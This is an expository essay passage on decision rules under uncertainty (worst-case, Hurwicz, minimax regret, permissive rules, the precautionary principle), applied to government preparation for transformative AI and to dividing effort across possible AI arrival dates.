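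The best argument for using a guess is that the government can't avoid taking a side. If it does nothing, it acts exactly as if it put the probability below 14%, so it might as well ask whether it believes that. But a government may have no single belief that would explain all its decisions. It could be equally unwilling to rely on an early or a late arrival, and the other rules are meant to describe that attitude.

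### The worst-case rule

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule called maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. In the worst case, an unprepared country loses 100 and a prepared one loses 40, so the rule favours preparing. Because it ignores probabilities, it would favour preparing even if the chance of an early arrival were one in a million.

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published a worst-case rule that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For each option, the government calculates the expected value under every probability in the set and keeps the lowest. It then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Both options do worst when p is 60%, where the expected loss is 60 if the government goes unprepared and 28 if it prepares. Under this rule, the government should therefore prepare.

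This rule explains the bets many people prefer with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. They prefer red to blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet with the better worst-case chance of winning, which is 1/3 rather than zero in the first choice and 2/3 rather than 1/3 in the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from assumptions about preferences. One is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a person who finds two options equally good never objects to letting a coin choose between them. This is plausible for the urn, where bets on blue and on yellow look equally good but each has an unknown chance of winning. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is half the chance of blue plus half the chance of yellow, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Another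 assumption is that combining each option with the same guaranteed prize doesn't change which one the person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these two assumptions and a few standard ones, such as ranking options consistently, chooses as if applying the worst-case rule to some set of probabilities.

But the theorem doesn't determine which set to use. It infers the set from a person's choices, so a bold person and a timid one could have the same evidence and act on different sets. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes a similar point about an older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. The probabilities that Savage's theorem derives from someone's choices need not correspond to anything in the world.

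Critics also object that the worst-case rule ignores most of the evidence. In the example, only the 60% estimate matters. If new research persuaded every adviser except the one who gave that estimate that the probability was below 5%, the rule would still compare 60 with 28. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how well the present policy works but has only partial evidence about a new one. Since the new policy might turn out worse, the worst-case rule keeps the present policy whatever the evidence shows. In climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) calls the rule's recommendations "often too conservative".

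Whoever sets the range has great power over the result, because one end of the range decides it. Suppose the government dismisses the adviser who said 60%, and the next highest estimate is 12%. The worst-case losses become 12 for going unprepared and 13.6 for preparing, so the advice changes from preparing to going unprepared. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory doesn't explain how to choose which possibilities to consider. People reject options they should have kept if the list is too short, and keep options they should have rejected if it is too long. They admit that advice to use a "credible" or "realistic" list doesn't help much, because those words are just as vague.

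The rule can also make the same government seem to hold two opinions about how likely an early arrival is. Suppose a bank offers it an investment that pays $100 billion if AI arrives early. Judged by itself, the investment is worth $2 billion, because the worst case is now that an early arrival is only 2% likely, whereas the government uses 60% when it stands to lose from one. Yet if it were unprepared, it would pay up to $60 billion for the same investment, because the payout would exactly cancel its loss. A Bayesian sees this as inconsistent, but a defender of the rule can answer that the investment is more useful to someone who needs the protection.

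### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested considering the best case as well as the worst. The government chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest to the best case. Both options do best when p is 2%, so their scores are:

Unprepared: 60α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + 58α

Prepared: 28α + 10.6(1 − α) = 10.6 + 17.4α

Preparing has the lower score if α, the weight on the worst case, is above about 0.21. A government would stay unprepared only if it were fairly optimistic, giving the best case at least nearly four times as much weight as the worst. The rule becomes the worst-case rule at α = 1 and a purely optimistic rule at α = 0. Troffaes (2018) compares the optimistic rule with several others in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*.

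Hurwicz's rule avoids the most extreme caution, but it still ignores everything between the ends of the range. It also requires a value for α, which describes the government's temperament, so evidence about AI can't supply it. When both options do worst at the same end, as here, choosing α amounts to choosing a probability. For example, setting α to one half gives the same scores as a best guess of 31%.

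### Minimising regret

Another rule, minimax regret, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski defines an option's regret as the gap between what it achieves and what the best available option would have achieved in the same circumstances.

The government would most regret preparing if p were 2%, when its expected loss would be 10.6 instead of 2, a regret of 8.6. It would most regret going unprepared if p were 60%, when its expected loss would be 60 instead of 28, a regret of 32. Since 8.6 is less than 32, this rule also favours preparing.

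Minimax regret counts the loss from needless caution, which the worst-case rule doesn't do here. If the range were 2% to 20%, the worst-case loss would be 20 unprepared and 16 prepared, so the worst-case rule would still favour preparing. But the largest regret would be 4 for staying unprepared and 8.6 for preparing, so minimax regret would favour staying unprepared. Dominitz and Manski show that in a choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. The midpoint is above break-even in the original example (31%) and below it with the narrower range (11%).

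This makes minimax regret less of an alternative to a single probability, because the government acts as a Bayesian would with a best guess at the midpoint of the range. Both ends of the range therefore matter, since a worried adviser can raise the midpoint by exaggerating and a sceptic can lower it, though not below 30% while the top stays at 60%.

Dominitz and Manski propose letting a possibility count in part, by multiplying its regret by a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1. Suppose the advisers' estimates are 2%, 20% and 60%, and the government fully accepts the first two but doubts the third. Preparing still has a regret of 8.6. Going unprepared has a regret of 4 at 20%, and of 32 times the degree of membership at 60%. The government should prepare if it gives the 60% estimate a membership above about 0.27. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to 1, so the government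 can lower one without raising the others. But it would have trouble explaining why it chose 0.3 rather than 0.2.

Manski also finds that minimax regret can favour a mix of two options over choosing only one. If the government could buy any fraction of the preparation, with cost and benefit in proportion, this rule would have it buy 79%. Its largest regret would then be 6.8, the same at both ends of the range, and lower than with either full preparation or none. This suits work like training inspectors, where half the money trains about half the people. It works less well for an emergency plan that is useless until it is finished.

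Climate researchers have used the rule when they can't agree on a model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of the models that connect emissions to economic damage. It averaged over uncertain quantities within each version, then compared policies by their largest regret across the versions. This favoured faster cuts in emissions. AI forecasters could do the same with their rival models of progress, using ordinary probabilities within each model and comparing policies by their largest regret across models.

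However, regret and worst-case reasoning do not always lead to action. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) sets out conditions in which a policymaker with unreliable estimates would do nothing under either rule. The paper recommends a more moderate rule, which is to act cautiously on the estimates. This rule does much better than inaction in most of the situations the paper considers.

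A well-known objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes a huge building project that assumes AI will arrive late. The country would gain $30 billion if AI does arrive late and lose $170 billion if it arrives early. If p is the probability of early arrival, the project's expected loss in billions of dollars is −30 + 200p, where a negative loss is a gain.

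| Option | Regret if p is 2% | Regret if p is 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Prepared | 36.6 | 0 | 36.6 |
| Building project | 0 | 62 | 62 |

The rule now ranks going unprepared above preparing, although it ranked them the other way before the project was proposed. The government rejects the project, and nothing about the other two options has changed. Someone who wanted to stop the preparation could do so by adding a bad option to the list. Preparing and going unprepared both give up the opportunity the project offers, so pointing to that opportunity would be a weak defence of the switch.

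### A rule that allows more than one answer

Some philosophers think a decision rule should not favor one option when the evidence doesn't support doing so. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes one such rule, maximality, and traces it to the economist Amartya Sen. Under maximality, a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. They may choose any option that no other option beats in this way.

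The government is therefore free to prepare or not, since preparing is better if the probability is above 14% and worse if it is below. It must not pay a contractor $50 billion for the same preparation, because paying $10 billion is better at every probability. If new evidence narrowed the range to 20% to 60%, the government would have to prepare.

The table gives each rule's advice for the original range and for the narrower one, with figures in billions of dollars.

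| Rule | Unprepared and prepared, 2% to 60% | Advice | Unprepared and prepared, 2% to 20% | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the midpoint | 31 and 19.3 | Prepare | 11 and 13.3 | Don't prepare |
| Worst-case rule | 60 and 28 | Prepare | 20 and 16 | Prepare |
| Hurwicz's rule with equal weights | 31 and 19.3 | Prepare | 11 and 13.3 | Don't prepare |
| Minimax regret | 32 and 8.6 | Prepare | 4 and 8.6 | Don't prepare |
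| Permissive rule | No single score | Either | No single score | Either |

Permissive rules differ in how much they allow. Suppose a half-measure costs $7 billion and cuts the loss from an early arrival to $60 billion. Going unprepared is better than the half-measure when p is below 17.5%, and full preparation is better when p is above 10%, so at least one of them is better at every probability. But neither is better across the whole range, so maximality allows the half-measure. E-admissibility, a stricter rule associated with Isaac Levi, excludes it because it allows only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts the two rules with the worst-case rule. Levi's rule seems better here, since nobody on the government's panel of advisers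 would recommend the half-measure, whatever their estimate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets of probabilities exist partly to represent cases in which the evidence doesn't rank the options. On this view, a theory that leaves them unranked describes the situation correctly. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to a minister who needs to know what to do. In a doctoral thesis that considers permissive rules for climate policy, Bradley calls his own conclusions "largely negative".

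Permissive rules also cause problems when decisions come one after another. Suppose the government can pay for preparation in two instalments of $5 billion. It pays the first, as the rule allows, and a new minister then decides whether to pay the second. From that point, finishing has an expected loss of 5 + 30p and stopping has an expected loss of 100p, so the break-even probability is now about 7%. That is still inside the range, so the rule also allows the minister to stop. If the minister stops, the government has wasted $5 billion, which is worse than never having started, whatever p is. The government can avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the beginning and keeping to it, but governments often replace ministers and change their plans.

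A permissive rule may be more useful for deciding what to say than what to do. A minister can tell every adviser that the $50 billion contract is a mistake, because each can confirm it from their own estimates. When choosing between preparing and not preparing, the minister has to admit that some reasonable advisers would reject the choice.

### When caution is dangerous too

So far, preparing has cost money but has not been dangerous. Suppose instead that the government's plan includes strict limits on AI, and that enforcing them abroad might start a conflict costing $400 billion. The advisers put the probability of this conflict, q, between 0 and 10%. The expected loss from preparing becomes:

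10 + 30p + 400q

The plan's worst case is now 10 + 18 + 40 = 68, while the worst case of going unprepared is still 60, so a government following the worst-case rule would reject the plan. If it had applied the rule only to the dangers of AI, it would have accepted the plan with equal confidence.

As the highest plausible probability of conflict rises, minimax regret turns against preparing before the worst-case rule does. If that probability were at most 7%, preparing would have a worst case of 56, so the worst-case rule would still support it. But its largest regret would be 36.6, compared with 32 for going unprepared. Someone with best guesses of 31% for an early arrival and 1% for a conflict would support the plan in either case, because preparing would lower the expected loss from 31 to 23.3.

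Delay could also cause harm without a conflict, for example by holding back new medicines. If someone imagines the dangers of only one option in detail, a worst-case argument will favour the other. A fair comparison requires examining both options equally closely, including the upper limits on p and q.

Only part of a plan may be dangerous. Suppose the government drops the limits on AI but keeps the inspectors and emergency plans, still at a cost of $10 billion, and the loss from an early arrival falls only to $50 billion. The expected loss of this partial plan, in billions of dollars, is 10 + 50p. Its worst case is 40, compared with 60 and 68 for the alternatives. Its largest regret is 12, compared with 32 for going unprepared and 48.6 for the full plan. With the best guesses of 31% and 1%, its expected loss is 25.5, slightly worse than the full plan's 23.3. The partial plan is the most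 robust of the three actions because it does reasonably well whichever adviser is right.

### The precautionary principle

Governments rarely say they are using the worst-case rule, but many have signed treaties that contain a related idea, the precautionary principle. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

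*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) separates a weak version of the precautionary principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, which is close to the point that an unknown probability isn't a low one. Under the strong version, if we can't rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Critics call the strong version vague and poorly justified, and say it considers only one kind of worst case when every policy carries some risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this last criticism, writing that the principle threatens to paralyse us by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, the strong version forbids both adopting the plan with strict limits on AI and going unprepared.

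The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by limiting when it applies. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and thought maximin made sense for them under three conditions:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
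- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The philosopher Hopster notes that many defenders of the principle set a similar condition, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, the principle would require precautions against any imaginable catastrophe, including the mugger's.

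In the original example, the first condition holds at least roughly. The second holds if the government hardly minds spending $10 billion. The third depends on what the $100 billion loss represents. A rich country could survive losing that much money, so its government would have no special reason to consider only the worst case. If the loss represented human extinction, the third condition would clearly hold.

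For proposals to stop or greatly slow AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person might care little about getting AI's benefits twenty years later, but a dying patient would care a great deal. If the restrictions could themselves cause a catastrophe, the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, and the argument for maximin fails. These conditions therefore support inexpensive preparation much better than they support a ban. They depend on values as well as evidence, since Rawls later gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two.

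*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that precaution has no single core, because the precautions people take in navigation are too varied for one principle and cannot be ranked from weak to strong. That is a good reason to ask which precaution someone is proposing before deciding whether the precautionary principle supports it.

Sunstein proposed a limited form of precaution, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should allow a large margin of safety, choose the cheapest way to achieve that margin, and demand less proof that the danger is likely. In the example, this would favour preparing and looking for a way to prepare that doesn't risk conflict.

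Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to take a similar approach to AI. They say that treaties and courts have extended the precautionary principle from the environment to public health, and that it now covers any serious threat to human life. They also connect the principle to the right to life in human rights treaties, which bind states and not companies but can require a state to protect people from what companies do. To illustrate the danger of waiting, they quote the warning "The proof, we fear, will kill us," which Vanuatu's ambassador gave climate negotiators in 1991.

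They also discuss a stronger reading that would make AI developers show that a product is safe before selling it. They reason that developers have most of the relevant information, but concede that this reading lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. On a weaker reading, the principle permits states to regulate but doesn't require them to, which would at least help a government defend its AI rules against a trade complaint. The principle's general standing is also in doubt, since a World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether it was part of general international law.

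Part of the legal argument also moves too quickly from rejecting an outcome to rejecting any risk of it. Druzin and colleagues are surely right that no research goal could justify human extinction, but states have to decide how much risk to accept. The same reasoning would forbid restrictions that had any chance of causing a nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues are more persuasive when they rely on court rulings that required states to investigate a danger, share information and cooperate. Those duties would be worth having even if p were 2%.

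Buchak's alternative to the strong principle gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. In one example, a music student has a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and a law student has a 99% chance of a career worth 1. Failure is worth 0 in both fields. The expected values are 1 for music and 0.99 for law, so someone who maximises expected value should choose music. A cautious person might instead weight the better outcome by the square of its probability, which makes music worth 0.1 and law 0.98.

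In the government's case, squaring the probability that AI doesn't arrive early lowers the break-even probability from 14% to about 7%. If p were 10%, the worse outcome would get a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the weighted losses would be 19 without preparation and 15.7 with it. The government would prepare, although the ordinary expected losses of 10 and 13 favour doing nothing. If preparation became expensive enough, the government would stop preparing, which the strong precautionary principle would not allow.

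Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about how much extra weight bad outcomes deserve, and that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, such as future generations, we should give bad outcomes as much weight as any reasonable person would. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this caution supports both Rawls and the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. But it doesn't replace the other rules, because the government still has to say which probability it is weighting, and both 7% and 14% are inside its range.

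### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these rules start from a list of what might happen, and for AI that list is incomplete. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people can't imagine all the relevant events. Radical uncertainty goes further than Knightian uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it.

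Dominitz and Manski deal with this by adding one more possibility to the list, for everything nobody has thought of. Its effects are unknown, but the government may be able to say how much better or worse it could make one option than another. Suppose preparing could turn out up to $100 billion worse than going unprepared, for some unforeseen reason. If the government gives this possibility a membership of 0.2, the weighted regret of preparing is 20. That is more than 8.6 but less than the 32 for going unprepared, so the government should still prepare. The advice would change only if the membership were above 0.32.

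If surprises could favour either option by the same amount, they would raise the regret of both options and could at most produce a tie. So unlisted outcomes are a reason for caution only if they threaten one option more than the other. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend the precautionary principle on these grounds. When we understand one option well but the other depends on unknown events, and most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks makes the second option look too good. This is a reason to be wary of both building AI systems unlike any that exist and imposing a worldwide ban, which is also untried, but it hardly counts against training more inspectors.

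*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a systematic way to add to the list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Relying on the first group leads to what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of expecting nothing worse than what has already happened. The paper's method moves events from the third group into the second.

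One team writes detailed scenarios of possible disasters. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process so that the underwriters' questions lead to better scenarios. In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average damage from each. If underwriters expected one kind of disaster once in 200 years, with damage of $40 billion, it would add $200 million a year to the estimate, while an estimate based only on past disasters would add nothing.

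The American government already asks insurers for something similar. In one exercise, it described a car bomb exploding on a Tuesday morning at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreading radioactive caesium. It specified the wind and the neighbourhoods affected, and insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. This works because insurers know what they cover in those neighbourhoods. But they had to estimate only how much they would lose. Estimating how likely an AI disaster is would be much harder, because underwriters have no claims records for one.

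Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the two teams should be independent and work on several kinds of risk at once. Independence seems wise, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it too believable. The underwriters also have to price the whole class of attacks that a story represents, not just the specific bombing it describes.

The method can reduce fear as well as increase it. Suppose the scenario team warns the government that hackers could use its new AI emergency system to cause chaos. While the worry is vague, an opponent of the preparations can imagine any amount of damage. Then the underwriters estimate the damage at about $50 billion, with a probability of at most 4%. This adds at most about $2 billion to the expected loss. In the original example, the worst case for preparing rises from $28 billion to $30 billion, which is still half the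 $60 billion for going unprepared.

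## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

A government or charity that prepares for transformative AI has to decide how soon it needs to be ready. Officials can write an emergency plan in months, but a new field of research takes a decade or more to grow. Planning only for the most likely arrival date could easily mean preparing for the wrong period. In Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026, the most likely American presidential term for the arrival of AI as good as top experts was the next one, from 2029 to 2033, but he gave that term only a 35% chance.

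### Planning for the whole range

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends planning for every date that experts find credible. He thinks people should work somewhat more on early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world will be least prepared for it. But he would still include projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding organisations, training researchers or rising through a government department.

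In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the full version of his July interview with Wiblin, Ord extended his example of the town beside a volcano. If the volcano may erupt within a year, the town has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so it needs an evacuation plan. If the eruption is ten years away, earthworks could save the houses too, and a town that had only planned its evacuation would have wasted the decade. Since nobody knows when the volcano will erupt, the town should start on both.

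Preparing for a late arrival differs from preparing for an early one partly because the world would have changed more by then. Ord points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only about nine years old. Nine years from now, other companies might lead the field, or governments might have taken it over. He sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but if it is ten years away, that might be the most important project. Unemployment above 10% could make slowing AI down a popular policy. A treaty that looks impossible today might then be possible, provided that diplomats had done the groundwork.

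No single person has to prepare for all of this. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of the interview, advises people to specialise within a shared portfolio. Somebody should work on each plausible period, but people well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. This is sensible, because someone who divides their week between emergency planning and a doctorate will probably do both badly. However, someone has to keep track of the whole portfolio, and at present nobody does. Ord suspects that AI safety specialists have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, but he says he can't be sure without knowing what everyone is working on. He is more confident that governments do too little about early arrival, which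 he considers the bigger mistake.

### The book that might come too late

Ord uses his own career as an example. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's delays and the time it takes for readers to act on it. With his 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, a book worth V in time and nothing afterwards has an expected value of:

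0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8V

The risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by a fifth, so the book is still the better choice if, arriving in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as whatever its author could finish quickly. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, which has a median in 2030, a book begun that month would more likely than not come too late, so it would have to do more than twice as much good as the quick work. Ord says it is not unusual for a long project to promise ten times the impact of a short one, and a book that good would be the better choice in either case.

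Ord concedes that quick work has another advantage. Few people work on AI safety and governance now, and many more probably will later, so an extra person makes more difference today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the danger of finishing too late. If this advantage doubled the value of the quick work, the book would have to be 2.5 times as good instead of 1.25 times. Taking everything into account, Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

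Some of Ord's own long projects have been very successful. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now meets many people who work on those threats because they read it. Giving What We Can, the charitable organisation he and William MacAskill launched in 2009, has more than 10,000 members. But these are examples of success from a period when AGI didn't arrive. Most books and new organisations have far less influence, so anyone who expects ten times the impact from a long project should first ask how often such projects achieve it.

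A long project can be useful before it finishes. A group that spends six years training researchers will have trained some of them after two. Someone who abandons a project because it would do the most good in 2032 may also lose the good it would have done by 2029, and the faster project they switch to may do less good even by 2029.

### Feeling foolish and choosing badly

Ord thinks many people avoid long projects because they imagine how they would feel if AI overtook them. He says an author who had finished a manuscript and was waiting for the printer when transformative AI arrived would feel like a "chump". He considers it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises this regret instead of the one that maximises impact, and says no textbook on rationality recommends doing so.

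Minimax regret, which favours the option with the smallest worst-case regret, doesn't support the fear of starting long projects either. Suppose a book would be worth 10 if it came out before AI overtook it and nothing otherwise, while quick work would be worth 1 in either case. Someone who writes the book and is overtaken misses out on 1, while someone who does the quick work and then sees decades pass without such AI misses out on 9. The rule therefore favours the book. People who avoid long projects for fear of feeling foolish are counting only the regret that is easier to imagine. The book also has the higher expected value unless the chance of being too late exceeds 90%.

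Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a project to develop a different kind of AI that people could be much more confident is safe. Wiblin remarked that the project will look a little irrelevant if AI starts improving itself rapidly next year. Ord answered that if governments one day consider a treaty to delay superintelligence, they will want to know whether there is a safer way to get its benefits. A credible alternative would let them accept a delay without giving up those benefits for good, whereas they might otherwise decide to take the risk. The project could therefore be valuable even if it never overtakes the leading companies.

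### Dividing a budget by presidential term

A simple model can turn Kokotajlo's March forecast into a budget. It assumes that work aimed at one presidential term helps only if AI arrives in that term. It also assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort adds the same value. For example, going from 10 researchers to 20 does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The model needs one more quantity, leverage, which is how much a given amount of work improves the outcome if AI arrives in a given period. With p for the probability of arrival in a term, L for leverage and x for the share of effort, the expected value of the whole budget is:

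p₁L₁ ln(x₁) + p₂L₂ ln(x₂) + p₃L₃ ln(x₃) + p₄L₄ ln(x₄)

A little extra effort on a term adds value at the rate pL/x. If that rate were higher for one term than for another, moving effort towards the first would increase the total value. The best division therefore gives every term the same rate, which makes each term's share of effort proportional to its probability times its leverage.

If leverage is equal in every term, the shares are simply the probabilities: 28%, 35%, 13% and 24%. If work for the current term has twice the leverage, its weight rises from 28 to 56 and the total rises from 100 to 128:

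56/128 = 44%, 35/128 = 27%, 13/128 = 10%, 24/128 = 19%

The table adds two other assumptions about leverage.

| Leverage | Current term, to January 2029 | Next term, to January 2033 | The term after, to January 2037 | Later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every term | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Double in the current term | 44% | 27% | 10% | 19% |
| Half in the current term | 16% | 41% | 15% | 28% |
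| Double in the term to January 2037 | 25% | 31% | 23% | 21% |

Doubling the leverage of early work makes the current term the first priority instead of the second, but more than half the effort still goes to later dates.

A moderate mistake about leverage does little harm in this model. Assuming equal leverage when early work has double leverage is as bad as dividing the budget correctly but having about 5% less of it. The opposite mistake is about equally bad. Heavily favoring one period can do much more harm. If leverage is equal, putting 90% of the effort into the current term is as bad as losing two thirds of the budget. Putting only 5% into it, as a complacent government might, is as bad as losing a quarter of the budget, or nearly half if early work has double leverage.

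The probabilities can matter more than the leverage. Ord's 80% interval begins three years ahead, so he gave roughly a 10% chance of arrival by early 2029. With double leverage, the current term's share of effort would be about 18% on his forecast. It would be 67% for someone who gives early arrival a 50% chance, which is in the middle of the range the AI Futures Project gave in November for arrival by the end of 2027.

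The model favours diversification because it assumes logarithmic returns, which make putting no effort into a term infinitely bad. This is hardly true of real budgets. If returns didn't diminish at all, the whole budget should go to the term with the highest product of probability and leverage. Real projects are somewhere in between. The first few people who study a neglected problem usually achieve more than the same number added to a large field, but some projects, such as a treaty negotiation, achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size.

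### Does early work have more leverage?

People who concentrate on early arrival usually give two reasons for thinking that their work has more leverage. Few others are preparing for it, and an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives before anyone is ready. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, accepts both but argues that they leave out half of the calculation. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. The value of the work is therefore:

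reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The note compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, its two authors estimated the chance that a world without a takeover would achieve something close to the best possible future. One of them gave the following figures, each assuming that the dangers above it in the table have been avoided.

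| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group gains control of almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No war, pandemic or other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People reflect well and can bargain with one another | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The published product for 2045 is 0.14, but the four figures multiply to 0.16. The second author's products are much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but the middle scenario is again the best. On these estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

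The middle scenario scores best because one danger is greater if the breakthrough comes early and another if it comes late. A sudden, early breakthrough makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In a late one, the authors expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence. They call several inputs guesses and say that on another day they might have ranked the earliest scenario highest. The numbers are too weak to support a firm conclusion, but the formula shows that a larger reduction in risk isn't enough to prove higher leverage.

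Forethought concludes that which arrival date someone should prepare for depends on what they have to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably do the most good by preparing for early arrival, when there would be too few skilled people and no time to train more. Donors should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The communities that fund this work have grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate their resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. By then they might also be able to pay for AI systems that do research. For work that would improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on the latest scenario, because such work is wasted if a takeover happens, and it thinks a takeover is less likely with more time to prepare.

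Defenders of work aimed at early arrival reply that it keeps much of its value if AI arrives late. A team that learns to detect deception in today's models can apply its skills to later ones, and a test built for 2027 may still be useful in 2032. Work aimed at late arrival seems to keep less of its value if AI arrives early, since a school outreach programme can't produce a senior researcher by next year. Defenders add that early arrival is easier to plan for, because the companies, technology and politicians involved will be much the same as today's.

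This reply can have a large effect on the budget. Divide the future into the current term and everything after it, and suppose that early work keeps half its value if AI arrives later, while late work does nothing for an early arrival. Each unit of early effort then takes only half a unit away from late preparation. In general, if s is the best share for early work without any transfer and t is the fraction of its value that transfers, the best share becomes:

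s / (1 − t)

If t is one half, the current term's share rises from 28% to 56% with equal leverage, and from 44% to 88% if early work has double leverage. So transfer can matter more than the difference in leverage originally in dispute.

How much of the work done for an early arrival stays useful in a late one varies by project. Research methods and trained people transfer well, but a plan that relies on friendly relations with one company's leaders may be worthless once another company is ahead. Some early work could even do harm later. Ord worries about safety advocates who sacrifice their principles to please whoever is in charge now, because if transformative AI arrives late, the sacrifice would have gained them nothing. Some of the work for a late arrival also has to begin early. Building a strong AI safety community in China, or supporting junior politicians who might later hold senior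 office, would take years whatever happens to the research agenda.

There is also a limit to what anyone can still do about the earliest dates. By December 2026, a project aimed at arrival before the end of 2027 has a year at most. The coming year could be unusually valuable for people who already know the field and have access to the companies. A student's work on arrival in 2027 would have almost no effect, even if arrival that year is quite likely.

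### What a government can do without choosing a date

A common argument holds that governments should plan for early arrival because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues make this case in a report for RAND. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will only have trained experts and built testing laboratories sooner than necessary, and both would be useful anyway.

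The report then gives the case against this argument. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems. Badly designed rules may burden start-ups more than large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source development, and hold back uses of AI that defend against attacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. The argument from unequal costs also has no natural stopping point, since its supporters can defend almost any extra safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

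Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different policies. The argument depends on low costs, which is reasonable for training experts but might not be for strict licensing of AI models. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Some investments are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a technology unlike today's. They include technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies make sense only for some dates. Imposing strict safety requirements in the next year or two makes sense only if transformative AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to unemployment makes sense only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to say openly which assumption each such policy depends on, and to reconsider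 it as evidence comes in.

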